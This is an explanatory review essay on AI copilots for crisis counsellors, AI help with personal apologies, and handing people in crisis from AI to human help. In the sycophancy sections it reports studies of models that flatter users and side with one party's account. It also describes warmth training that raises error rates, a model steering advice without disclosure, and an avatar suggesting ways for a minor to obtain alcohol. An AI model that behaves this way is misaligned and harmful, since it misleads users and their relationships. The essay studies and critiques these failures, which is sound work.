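As an AI improves, a reviewer who used to help can start doing more harm than good, even if they work just as carefully. Suppose the reviewer spoils 4% of good drafts. If 700 of 1,000 drafts are good, the reviewer spoils 28 and has to fix more than 28 of the 300 bad ones to do more good than harm, which is easy. If 950 are good, the reviewer spoils 38 and has to fix more than 38 of only 50 bad ones.

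But counting messages gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a missed suicide plan. If sending a bad draft does ten times as much harm as spoiling a good one, the reviewer in the second case only has to fix four of the 50. Review can therefore be worthwhile in a crisis chat even if it makes the average message slightly worse. This difference in harm may also be a reason to have reviewers look for dangerous errors first and leave harmless wording alone, although wording that doesn't sound like the counsellor may matter for the relationship.

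Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks where people made decisions. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but there were few of these experiments and their average gain could have been due to chance. Working with a copilot involves both kinds of task. Writing a reply is creative work, whereas choosing whether to send one the copilot drafted is a decision, so a counsellor who accepts more full drafts does less writing and more deciding. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI gets better, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, at least where it doesn't matter who wrote the words.

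### Losing skills on the job

Counsellors who stop writing their own replies may also gradually lose the judgement they need to assess the AI's replies. Many counsellors at the Indian helpline feared this, but the best-known measurement of such a loss comes from medicine.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and would matter to patients.

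This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The work is also very different from counselling, because spotting a growth on a screen depends on visual vigilance, while answering a grieving client depends on listening, memory and finding words. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling on helplines, and its method of measuring what people do when the AI is off is a way to do so, but its results can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be on a helpline.

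Helplines would also find a loss of skill harder to detect, because counselling has no measure as clear as the agreed one for how often endoscopists find adenomas. A helpline could ask trained raters to score unaided chats from before and after it introduces a copilot, without telling them which are which.

### Building skills in training

AI can also help people improve if they use it to practise. Louie and colleagues tested this with 94 novice counsellors from the US and Britain, who chatted by text with AI-simulated patients. Everyone did a ten-minute chat, then practised for 20 minutes with a second patient, then did another ten-minute chat with a third. A randomly chosen half got AI feedback during the practice. It identified and explained strengths and weaknesses in replies they had already sent, and suggested an alternative. Nobody had feedback in the final chat, so the experiment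 measured what people could do without it.

| Share of replies showing the skill | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15 (p = 0.001) |
| Good reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (p = 0.32) |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (p = 0.30) |
| Suggestions that needed improvement | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (p = 0.91) |

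The changes are in percentage points from the first chat to the last. Feedback clearly helped with empathy, mostly by preventing a decline. The feedback group also improved at questions and reflections, as Louie and colleagues report, but the difference between that group and the one that only practiced could easily be due to chance.

The decline in empathy among people without feedback is more surprising, since twenty minutes of practice shouldn't make people less kind. Louie and colleagues plausibly suggest that both groups learned to give bad advice less often because the simulated patients resisted advice. The patients didn't respond any better to empathy, so people without feedback had no reason to keep offering it. The third patient was also less forthcoming, which may have led people to ask more questions and show less sympathy. A badly designed simulator could therefore teach bad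 habits quickly.

The size of the empathy gain is uncertain because the replies were scored by software that the researchers had trained partly on the same expert-annotated conversations used to build the feedback system. The scores may therefore favour the feedback group, as HAILEY's may have favoured assisted replies. The study is promising evidence about short-term learning, but it had no group that practised without AI and did not test whether the gains lasted beyond the 75-minute session or carried over to real clients.

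The participants were poor judges of their own progress. Those who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and asking open questions while showing less empathy, and the weakest performers overestimated themselves most. The Indian counsellors who thought the copilot had improved their skills may be right, but their own impressions are weak evidence.

Feedback can also discourage people. One participant received criticism on six of seven replies and felt that nothing would ever be right for the AI, and also worried about becoming an "off the shelf counselor". A volunteer who feels like this might quit, so showing one example of each recurring problem may be better than flagging every reply.

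Converse, Louie and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training*, tried a voice version of the system over two terms with first-year doctoral students. Nine students compared the AI's feedback with their classmates' and found the classmates' more helpful. They complained that the AI made transcription errors and focused narrowly on empathy. In the second term, 25 students valued holding a whole conversation with a simulated patient, which the course's video exercises didn't allow. But 22 of the 25 worried about AI replacing support from their peers, and instructors still had to spend time adding their own feedback. The study measured students' opinions, not their skills. Both experiments also used a feedback model based on Llama 2, which is now very old. Newer models might give better feedback, but students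 would still want to learn from one another.

### Designs that protect skills

The same advice can have opposite effects when given during a chat and in training. If a suggestion appears before the counsellor has thought of a reply, it saves them the effort of finding one, but that effort may be how they learn. Feedback after they reply lets them try first and then compare. Louie and colleagues cite studies in which suggestions during a task distracted learners, encouraged over-reliance and sometimes left them worse off once the AI was gone. But feedback after a reply comes too late to help the client who received that reply. A helpline therefore has reason to use both, with more feedback for trainees and more live help for people who can already manage without it.

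Researchers have proposed several ways to give live help without weakening the counsellor's skills. Most of them are still only proposals.

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Feedback after the reply, in training | Louie and colleagues found better empathy than with practice alone, but only on the same day |
| Suggestions only after the counsellor has written something | HAILEY's edits improved replies, but the trial didn't isolate the effect of writing first or test skills afterwards |
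| Small pieces of help, such as one phrase or a safety flag | The interview study didn't isolate the effect of size. Nobody in these studies tested the effect on skills |
| Suggestions only on request or in certain phases of a chat | Pham and colleagues and Sim and colleagues propose forms of this. Neither compared it with constant suggestions |
| Regular work without AI | Not tested as protection against deskilling |

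Delaying suggestions is the most attractive untested idea. A copilot could wait until the counsellor has typed a sentence, then comment on it or offer an edit. The counsellor would then have their own view to compare with the AI's, which should make them better at both reviewing and writing. Emergency alerts, such as one about pills, should still appear at once.

Regular shifts without AI may not be enough to protect counsellors' skills if nobody comments on their work, since Louie and colleagues' practice-only group became less empathetic. Switching off a useful copilot could also harm real clients. A helpline could instead have counsellors practise difficult chats with simulated clients and ask a supervisor to go through the replies with them.

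### Who answers for a harmful message

Suppose an AI copilot drafts a cheerful reply to a client who has just mentioned pills, the counsellor sends it, and the client takes an overdose. A person has to answer for that message because, as Lloyd (2026) points out in *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits*, a chatbot isn't accountable to a licensing board, a code of ethics or a supervisor.

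The counsellor is the easiest person to blame for an error in an AI-drafted message, because their name is on it. Blaming them is fair if they had a reasonable chance of catching the error. If the helpline gave them four chats at once and a thirty-second target, much of the blame belongs to the helpline's managers. If the software never passed the client's last message to the AI, the developer should answer for that. Holding only the counsellor responsible gives the people who could fix the problem little reason to do so. This is an argument about fairness, and courts may divide liability differently.

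Working out what happened requires a log of the draft, the message the counsellor sent, everything the AI had received at that point, the version of the model and its instructions, and any alerts the counsellor dismissed. The log should also record the time between the draft appearing and the counsellor sending it. A two-second gap shows that the counsellor didn't read a 100-word draft, but a one-minute gap is little evidence that they did, because they may have spent it in another chat.

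Such a log is also a detailed record of people's worst moments, so the helpline has to limit who can open it and how long it is kept. People care about privacy even when little is at stake. In the first term of Converse and colleagues' study, students could submit recordings of role-plays with classmates for AI feedback, and privacy concerns were one reason there was little data on that feedback. Counsellors may also write more defensively if managers use the log to rank them, so managers would do better to use it only for investigating incidents and reviewing samples.

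### Illinois's limits on AI in therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025) lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary support in therapy, provided they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". It became law on 1 August 2025 as *Public Act 104-0054*, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

| What the AI does | Position under the Act |
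|---|---|
| Schedules appointments, handles bills or keeps therapy notes | Permitted |
| Helps with notes from a recorded or transcribed session | Permitted if the client knows its purpose and consents in writing |
| Proposes a treatment plan | Prohibited unless the professional reviews and approves it |
| Drafts a comforting reply for the therapist to send | Unclear, and possibly prohibited |
| Comforts a client directly | Prohibited |
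| Detects a client's emotions or mental state | Prohibited |
| Makes a therapeutic decision by itself | Prohibited |

The Act is unclear about AI-drafted messages to clients, the case that matters most for copilots. A draft doesn't "directly interact" with the client, so that prohibition seems not to apply, but the Act also allows professionals to use AI only for the two kinds of support. It defines supplementary support as work that doesn't involve therapeutic communication, a term that covers written emotional support, reassurance and empathy. On a strict reading, a therapist in Illinois therefore may not ask an AI to draft a reassuring sentence for a client, though they may ask it for a treatment plan and approve it. The legislators may not have intended this, and a court or the state regulator could read the Act more loosely.

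Human review can replace disclosure in California. In Illinois, it makes an AI treatment plan acceptable but may not do the same for a comforting message from an AI. Illinois comes closer to treating the relationship itself as something to protect, though bluntly.

The ban on detecting mental states could also do harm, because the Act has no explicit exception for alerts that a client sounds suicidal, which are among the most useful things a copilot can produce. A tool that only searches for words such as "pills" might be allowed, but a better tool that recognises despair in unusual language seems closer to detecting a mental state. A narrower rule could ban AI from diagnosing clients while allowing it to alert a professional to danger.

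The Act exempts peer support, which it defines as non-clinical help from people with lived experience. The exemption protects informal help from heavy regulation, but it also leaves the least trained users with the fewest limits on what an AI may write for them. Sim and colleagues' experts would probably want the opposite. A volunteer crisis line can't assume it is exempt, because its volunteers may have no lived experience of mental illness.

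### Social workers already using AI

Many professionals have started using AI before settling these questions. Borah and colleagues surveyed 1,179 American social workers between October 2025 and February 2026, with help from the National Association of Social Workers, and found that 63.5% used AI in their current job. The most common uses were correspondence and reports (32.5%) and clinical documentation (29.1%), which resemble the support that Illinois permits.

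Smaller groups used AI in work closer to the client relationship: 12.0% to generate new interventions for clients, 5.7% to engage with clients through tools such as chatbots, and 4.7% to assess clients' mental health. Some of those uses could be illegal for a licensed professional in Illinois. The survey doesn't show how carefully respondents checked the output, although many who described their other uses stressed the need to verify it. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the whole profession.

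Two-thirds of respondents (66.8%) said clear guidelines on the ethical use of AI would help them, and 53.4% wanted training. Professional bodies have been slow to provide guidance, according to research described in the University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026). Lloyd reports that by September 2026 a working group of the National Association of Social Workers was recommending extra guidance on applying the association's code of ethics to AI. If guidance requires social workers to read every draft before sending it, their employers will need to give them time to do so.

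## Assistants that help people with their own relationships

A man missed his grandmother's funeral because of work, and his sister, who arranged it alone, has stopped answering his calls. He asks a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to write her an apology. He has no training in difficult conversations, no guidelines to follow and no supervisor to review his messages.

The brother's part in the quarrel may matter more than the lack of supervision. A counsellor reviewing an AI draft has read the client's own messages and has no stake in who was right. The brother is the AI's only source of information about his sister, and he also decides whether the draft is fair to her. If he leaves out that she begged him to come, the AI can't correct the omission, and he probably won't. His sister hasn't agreed to let an AI read her texts or help answer them, and she may never find out that it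 did.

### Authentic feelings and authentic phrasing

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied how people publicly describe using AI in romantic relationships. They collected 131 items from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 essays and news articles. Of these, 62 came from people who had used AI themselves and only 26 from partners on the receiving end. The search terms included phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", so the collection probably overrepresents secret and disputed use, as the researchers acknowledge. It shows what reasons people give, but not how common each one is.

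People most often said they had the feeling but lacked the words. One was sorry but couldn't find a way to say so without sounding defensive. Wang and Luppi call putting a feeling into words a partner can take in "articulation labor". They separate it from the work of having the feeling, which nobody can do for someone else. Many users therefore considered an apology authentic if they meant it, no matter who had phrased it. One compared AI help to picking out a greeting card. Others replied that if someone needs AI to write an apology, "it isn't really coming from you".

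The distinction is useful, but it has two weaknesses. First, people defending their use of AI have a reason to say that the feeling was already there, and they could say so even if they felt very little. Second, some users worked out what they felt while typing. One couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT asked a question. If finding the words helps to form the feeling, an AI that supplies the words may influence the feeling too.

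Saying an apology is also part of the act of apologizing, as Wang and Luppi point out, so a partner may feel that someone who had an assistant write the words has left part of the apology undone. This objection would hold even if the partner were certain that the remorse was real, so it is separate from the worry that easy messages are weak evidence of care.

### Hidden ghostwriters and shared mediators

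Wang and Luppi use the term "covert triad" for an exchange that looks like a conversation between two people but includes an AI as a third party that only one of them knows about. The AI becomes a third party when it interprets the partner's behaviour and proposes what to say and why, but not when it only corrects spelling.

In one widely read thread, a wife discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he gave her and for several months of apologies. The top comment objected mainly to the lying. Such a discovery can spoil old messages as well as the latest one, because the recipient has to reconsider everything she thought he had written himself.

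Another couple used ChatGPT openly. They kept having the same argument about chores, so they asked its voice mode to "translate" each side to the other. The woman found this "weirdly helpful" because neither of them had to be the bad guy. Both could hear what the AI was told and correct it at the time, which isn't possible when one partner discloses the AI's use afterwards. A shared AI can still favour whoever explains their side better, and using a separate AI each is worse. Wang and Luppi cite research in which someone's partner announced, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend".

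Admitting to AI help is risky. In the collection, bad reactions to disclosure far outnumbered good ones, although the search terms were more likely to turn up bad ones. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but she came to see it as a sign that he cared, and it led to some conversations they had been avoiding. The brother might do better to explain why he used AI than to say only that he used it. If he wrote "I got help with this because I kept making excuses", his sister would at least learn something about him.

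Using AI to interpret a partner's messages raises a separate problem, because the user shares the partner's words as well as their own. An interviewee in another study that Wang and Luppi cite hesitated to paste in a partner's messages because "it's also their texts". An assistant can often work from a short summary without names, though a summary makes the account even more one-sided.

### Help with finding the words

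Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans aged 18 to 25 what they would want from an AI when upset. All had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. In hour-long video sessions, each participant chose two of four scenarios: telling someone close about their mental health, handling a conflict, learning to cope with emotions, and getting professional care. They then arranged cards to show what the AI should do and what it should leave to people.

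For difficult messages, participants mostly wanted material to rework. One took the phrases he liked and put them into his own words, "So that whatever I say is still my words." Another had used AI often enough to learn a structure for disagreeing with her family. Liu and Ishfaq recommend that AI help users say what they mean instead of speaking for them. It could offer several phrasings, point out missing context and avoid exaggerating the emotion.

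This is sensible advice, but it partly reflects how the study worded its scenarios. The conflict scenario told participants that they were turning to the AI "not to take your side, but to help you steady yourself". The disclosure scenario said they wanted help deciding whether, when and how to speak. A scenario about someone who simply wanted a breakup text written might have produced different answers.

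One participant had apologised to someone after a chatbot told him he was in the wrong. When ChatGPT agreed with him at other times, he became more confident and would invite the other person to ask it too. He treated its verdict as independent, although it was based only on his account. Another participant didn't want the AI to make the other person "feel like a villain".

### Agreement with one side of a quarrel

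Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is justified. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose posts where the vote had gone against the writer, yet the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. Reddit voters are no moral authority, but the researchers found similar results when they used other people's judgements.

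They then tested how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. In two others, 1,605 people in total imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. Everyone rated how right they felt, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things, on scales from 1 to 7.

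| Sycophantic reply compared with critical reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were clear but smaller for real conflicts, where people presumably had firmer views. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Participants still trusted the sycophantic AI more, and some called it "objective" or "fair".

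Every participant used an AI that either encouraged them to feel they were right or told them they were wrong. Without a group that used no AI, the results can't show whether the first AI made people less willing to apologise or the second made them more willing. Leaving out a neutral AI was understandable, since people often read neutral replies as approval. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the exchange but didn't follow up to see who apologised.

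*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people without AI, and its results are more reassuring. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They said which way they leaned, and then some discussed the decision with an AI. It gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, this effect almost disappeared, but people still didn't move further apart than without AI.

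Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected AI advice to push people apart. It probably didn't because even a slanted adviser can provide useful information. People's choices moved closer together when the AI stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments.

That explanation is also why the result may not apply to the brother. An investor can learn about risk from an AI, but the AI's only information about the sister is what the brother has told it. None of the 30 decisions involved repairing a relationship. Cheng and colleagues therefore offer the more relevant evidence about quarrels, while Conlon and Schwardmann give good reason not to assume that a sycophantic assistant is worse than no advice.

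### Tests of models from 2026

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models released after those in the Reddit study. They took 1,000 conflicts from the same forum and presented each from both sides, in separate conversations. They asked the model to judge only whether the narrator was in the wrong. They ran the test through both the consumer apps and the API, which lets developers use a model in their own software. The table shows how often the model judged that neither narrator was in the wrong.

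| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |

If the brother and sister had each asked ChatGPT about their quarrel, there is a substantial chance it would have sided with both. The figures also show that API tests, which most research on sycophancy relies on, can give badly wrong results for the apps people use. However, the one-word verdict was artificial, since in an ordinary chat the model could say that both siblings had a point. The study also measured softer forms of sycophancy, such as muted criticism, but those results deserve less weight because the judge was GPT-4o, which agreed only weakly with human raters.

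Newer models have not eliminated the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear trend after 2024. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in Anthropic's own sycophancy audit, averaging 1.60 compared with 1.77 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The audit measures excessive praise, agreement or contrition in general, so a low score doesn't show how well a model handles a one-sided story.

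Models can also side against the person telling the story, though. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account of a conflict that originally ended with the narrator asking whether they were at fault. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and left the events unchanged, three of four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. The brother could therefore get a different verdict by changing his tone, even if he gave the same facts about his sister.

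Training a model to disagree more may lead it to criticise people who have done nothing wrong. For this reason, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which develops a training method against sycophancy, also measures excessive criticism. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examines the risk that a model steers advice towards its own opinion without saying so. If the brother wants to wait a week before writing, an assistant that thinks he should write today ought to say so rather than leave out the reasons for waiting.

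Liu and Ishfaq suggest, more practically, that the assistant separate support for a user's feelings from agreement with their interpretation. The assistant can tell the brother that his sister's silence must be painful without calling it unreasonable. It also must not treat every quarrel as a misunderstanding with two equal sides. Someone afraid of a violent partner may need help getting away, and asking them to consider the partner's feelings could make them doubt a correct judgement.

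### The cost of training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model to use a warm tone can make it less reliable, even though such a tone seems right for someone who has missed a funeral. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the original and warm versions of each model on factual and medical questions with known answers.

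The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 12.1 points when the user expressed both an emotion and a mistaken belief. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed for most of the models, so a developer who checked only those tests could easily miss the problem.

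Training in any style can make a model perform worse, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which makes warmth the most likely cause of the losses, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

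These results come from older models and questions with clear answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has the same effect. They found only early evidence of a similar problem in personal advice. Still, the brother's message could easily combine sadness with a mistaken belief, such as "she knows I couldn't get time off".

Warm wording doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people the same kind of advice in a friendly or a neutral style, and the style did not detectably affect how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The danger is that training a model to sound kind also changes what it tells people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of honest but kind disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

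### What developers want their assistants to do

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude acts for its user while weighing other people's interests, so it should help a brother write an apology to his sister but shouldn't help him manipulate her. Claude should also respect the user's autonomy and, according to the technology news site The Decoder's account of the constitution, "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". That favours writing the apology when he asks, without first making him prove that he deserves help.

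When people seek emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with empathy, be honest about its limitations as an AI and consider their wellbeing. Anthropic treats sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as a failure of honesty. Its constitution relies mostly on broad principles because, Anthropic says, specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Broad principles suit family quarrels, which vary widely, but they also make Claude's behaviour harder to predict and test.

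Ibrahim and colleagues cite the February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, as aiming to make models "empathetic" and "engaging". Both companies want their models to be empathetic. Engagement is a more doubtful goal here, since an enjoyable conversation with an assistant can help someone put off a painful one with a sister. Stated aims also don't guarantee how a model will behave. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

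Respect for users' choices is hardest to apply when users come to depend on the assistant. Several of Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted an AI to help less as their own skills grew, and one thought it should stop answering if the same question kept coming up. But refusing to help the brother with his fifth apology would hardly treat him as an adult. An assistant that remembers the first four could mention them, ask whether he wants to try a first draft himself, and still help if he says no.

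### Three ways to answer the brother

Suppose the brother writes only, "I missed Gran's funeral because of work and my sister won't talk to me. Write her an apology." The assistant could write the message at once, ask questions first, or offer to comment on a draft he writes himself. No study has compared these responses, so what follows is mostly reasoning from the evidence above.

**Writing it at once** is fastest and gives him exactly what he asked for. It can help someone who has stared at an empty screen for an hour and would otherwise send nothing. A draft might begin, "I'm so sorry I left you to do this alone. I should have found a way to be there, and I've thought about it every day since."

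The draft sounds good, but the AI has no information about whether he could have found a way to be there or has thought about it every day. If he sends it unchanged, he may be lying to his sister about his remorse. He may also be apologising for the wrong thing. She might accept that he couldn't come but be furious that he told her by text the night before. The assistant can reduce both risks by keeping the draft short, leaving out claims about his feelings that he hasn't made, and marking a gap where he can explain what happened when he found out he couldn't come.

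**Asking questions first** could bring out the late text message. "What has she told you about why she's upset?" is a good opening question because it shifts his attention to her. "How would she describe what happened?" then has him tell the story from her point of view. He may answer unfairly, but he has to consider her side, which sycophantic replies tended to leave out. If he says she had asked him three times to help with the arrangements, the apology needs to cover more than one missed day.

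Questions also have drawbacks. Five in a row can feel like an interrogation, particularly to someone who is grieving too, and he might give up. They draw out more private information about his sister, who hasn't agreed to share it. The account also stays one-sided, because every answer comes from him. The assistant should ask only what could change the message, often one or two questions, and write the apology anyway if he doesn't want to answer. If an answer suggests that he may harm himself, the assistant should prioritize getting him human help over writing the apology.

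**Commenting on his draft** lets the assistant help while he does most of the work and keeps his own voice. He might write, "I'm sorry I missed it, but you know what my job is like, and you never asked if the date suited me." The assistant could point out that everything after "I'm sorry I missed it" defends him, and ask whether he wants to say that now. He might cut it and add that he should have phoned. The result would probably be plainer than an AI's version, but his sister would recognise it as his. He may also notice the next time he follows an apology with "but".

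This response fits Liu and Ishfaq's advice best, and the draft shows the assistant how he is treating her, which his account of the quarrel may not. But it doesn't help someone who can't write a draft, and criticism of a first attempt can hurt. Too many comments can also make the message less personal. One recipient in Wang and Luppi's collection complained that long, emotional messages had all begun to sound the same.

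Requiring everyone to write first would be especially unfair to people who struggle with language. The brother might have severe dyslexia or aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, or he might be writing in a language he barely knows. A clumsy two-line message could take him an hour, and he might not be able to write a fluent one at all. His sister would be wrong to treat his writing ability as a measure of how much he cares.

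Such a user may need the AI to write nearly everything, but he can still decide what the message says. He could dictate a few words ("sorry, late text, should have called") and have the AI turn them into sentences. The AI could then read each sentence aloud and ask whether it is true, or offer two short versions to choose between. Open questions may be as hard for him to answer as a draft is to write, so yes-or-no questions would work better. Neither Wang and Luppi nor Liu and Ishfaq set out to study disability or writing in a second language. Disabled users should help to test any design like this.

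For most people, the assistant can both offer a draft and ask questions. It could give the brother three honest sentences with a gap in the middle for him to fill, and ask what his sister has said about the funeral. If he already has a draft, it should start from that. The assistant may need to ask fewer questions about a breakup text, because the user doesn't have to justify leaving. It may need to ask more about a reply in the middle of a quarrel, because the writer often hasn't accepted any blame, and agreeing with them could harden their position before the other person can answer.

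## Passing a person from AI to human help

Suppose the brother is halfway through his apology when he types, "They'd all be better off without me anyway." He may be feeling sorry for himself or thinking about suicide. The assistant has to set the apology aside and find out which, then help him reach a person if he is in danger. On a helpline with a copilot, a counsellor is already reading the chat, but a general assistant has no counsellor ready to step in.

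A handover from an AI to a human has five steps, and a system can get four of them right and still fail the person:

- **Detection** is noticing that someone may need a human. A system that looks only for explicit words will miss the brother's remark.
- **Decision** is choosing what to do about it. The system may only show a phone number to someone who is about to act, or alert the police about someone who is writing a crime novel.
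- **Consent** is finding out whether the person agrees to the contact and to what the human will learn. They may refuse, or agree just to end the questions.
- **Transfer of information** is telling the human what they need to know. If they learn too little, the person has to tell a painful story again. If they learn too much, the system has exposed things the person said in confidence.
- **Confirmation** is checking that a human has taken over. A message can arrive and sit unread until morning.

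### False alarms when few people are at risk

A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Even if both are high, most of the detector's alerts will be false when very few people are at risk.

Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are at acute risk, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would flag 135 of the people at risk (0.9 × 150) and about 999 of the other 99,850 users (1%).

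| | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| No alert | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 alerts, or about 12%, are correct, and the detector still misses 15 people.

A stricter setting would cause fewer false alarms but miss more people. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 60%, there would be 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, but 60 people at risk would get no alert.

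The original detector's alerts would be much more reliable on a helpline. If 10,000 of 100,000 clients were at acute risk, it would raise 9,000 correct alerts and 900 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be correct. A developer therefore can't test a detector on helpline chats and expect its alerts to be as reliable in a general assistant.

The assumed rate of 150 in 100,000, or 0.15%, matches the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) of the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate includes some people who are not in immediate danger and misses some who are but write nothing about it. OpenAI also counted these conversations using a detector prone to the same kinds of error, and it warned that the figure could change materially. There seems to be no newer estimate.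 NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that over a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, but this figure comes from OpenAI's data from the previous autumn.

If only one alert in eight is correct, the first response to an alert has to be small. Horvitz's rule implies that weak evidence is enough to justify a response that does little harm when it's unnecessary. The grading below is an untested suggestion.

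| Response | Harm if the alert is false | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the person meant | A moment's awkwardness | Any sign of distress |
| Offer a helpline | Mild annoyance | An automated alert |
| Have a trained person read the chat | Loss of privacy | Strong or repeated signs |
| Notify someone the person chose in advance | Embarrassment, perhaps a strained relationship | After a human has reviewed the chat |
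| Call emergency services | A frightening visit, perhaps from the police | When a human judges the danger immediate |

The first response also improves the others. If the brother answers that he only meant he was bad company, the assistant can return to the apology. If he says he has been thinking about dying, the assistant has much better evidence than his first remark provided. Some of the 999 false alerts will concern people who are miserable but not in acute danger, and a helpline may be what they need.

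Having a person review every alert is too slow and expensive. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and the imaginary detector would produce roughly nine million alerts a week among them.

### Signs that a system misses

*Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI therapist with an animated body would recognise danger and respond safely. Two psychotherapists played patients in 12 scripted scenarios about suicide and substance use, producing 24 conversations with an avatar running on GPT-4o. Two others rated the avatar's answers.

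They found critical responses in seven conversations (29%, 95% confidence interval 15% to 49%) and highly critical ones in three (12.5%). The worst ratings all came from the conversations about alcohol. When a supposedly underage user asked how to get alcohol for a birthday, the avatar answered, "Maybe your parents can buy it for you if they agree", and later suggested an older sister. When asked where to get a powerful anaesthetic, it gave an accurate warning but did not ask why the person wanted it or offer help. That answer could pass a test for dangerous information but still fail as a first step towards passing the person to human help.

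The two therapists who played the patients reported no risky or harmful information in any conversation. They may have been judging something narrower than the raters were, but this suggests that people can easily overlook what a polite reply leaves out. The raters gave the same score in only 13 of 60 comparisons. The study used four therapists, no real patients and a model from 2024, so it can't show how often a current system would fail. It is more useful for showing that safety tests should check for missing help as well as harmful content.

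Some warning signs are clear only when messages are read together. A question about tall bridges is alarming when the same person has just mentioned losing their job, perhaps in a separate chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spread over several conversations. The summaries also reduce privacy, because the company holds a note about a person's crisis even if it never contacts anyone.

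### Why people in a crisis turn to AI

A helpline number is of little use to someone who has already decided not to call. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written testimony from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI during a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 experts, mainly clinicians and advocates. They chose written testimony over interviews for the 53 because writing is less likely than talking to revive a trauma.

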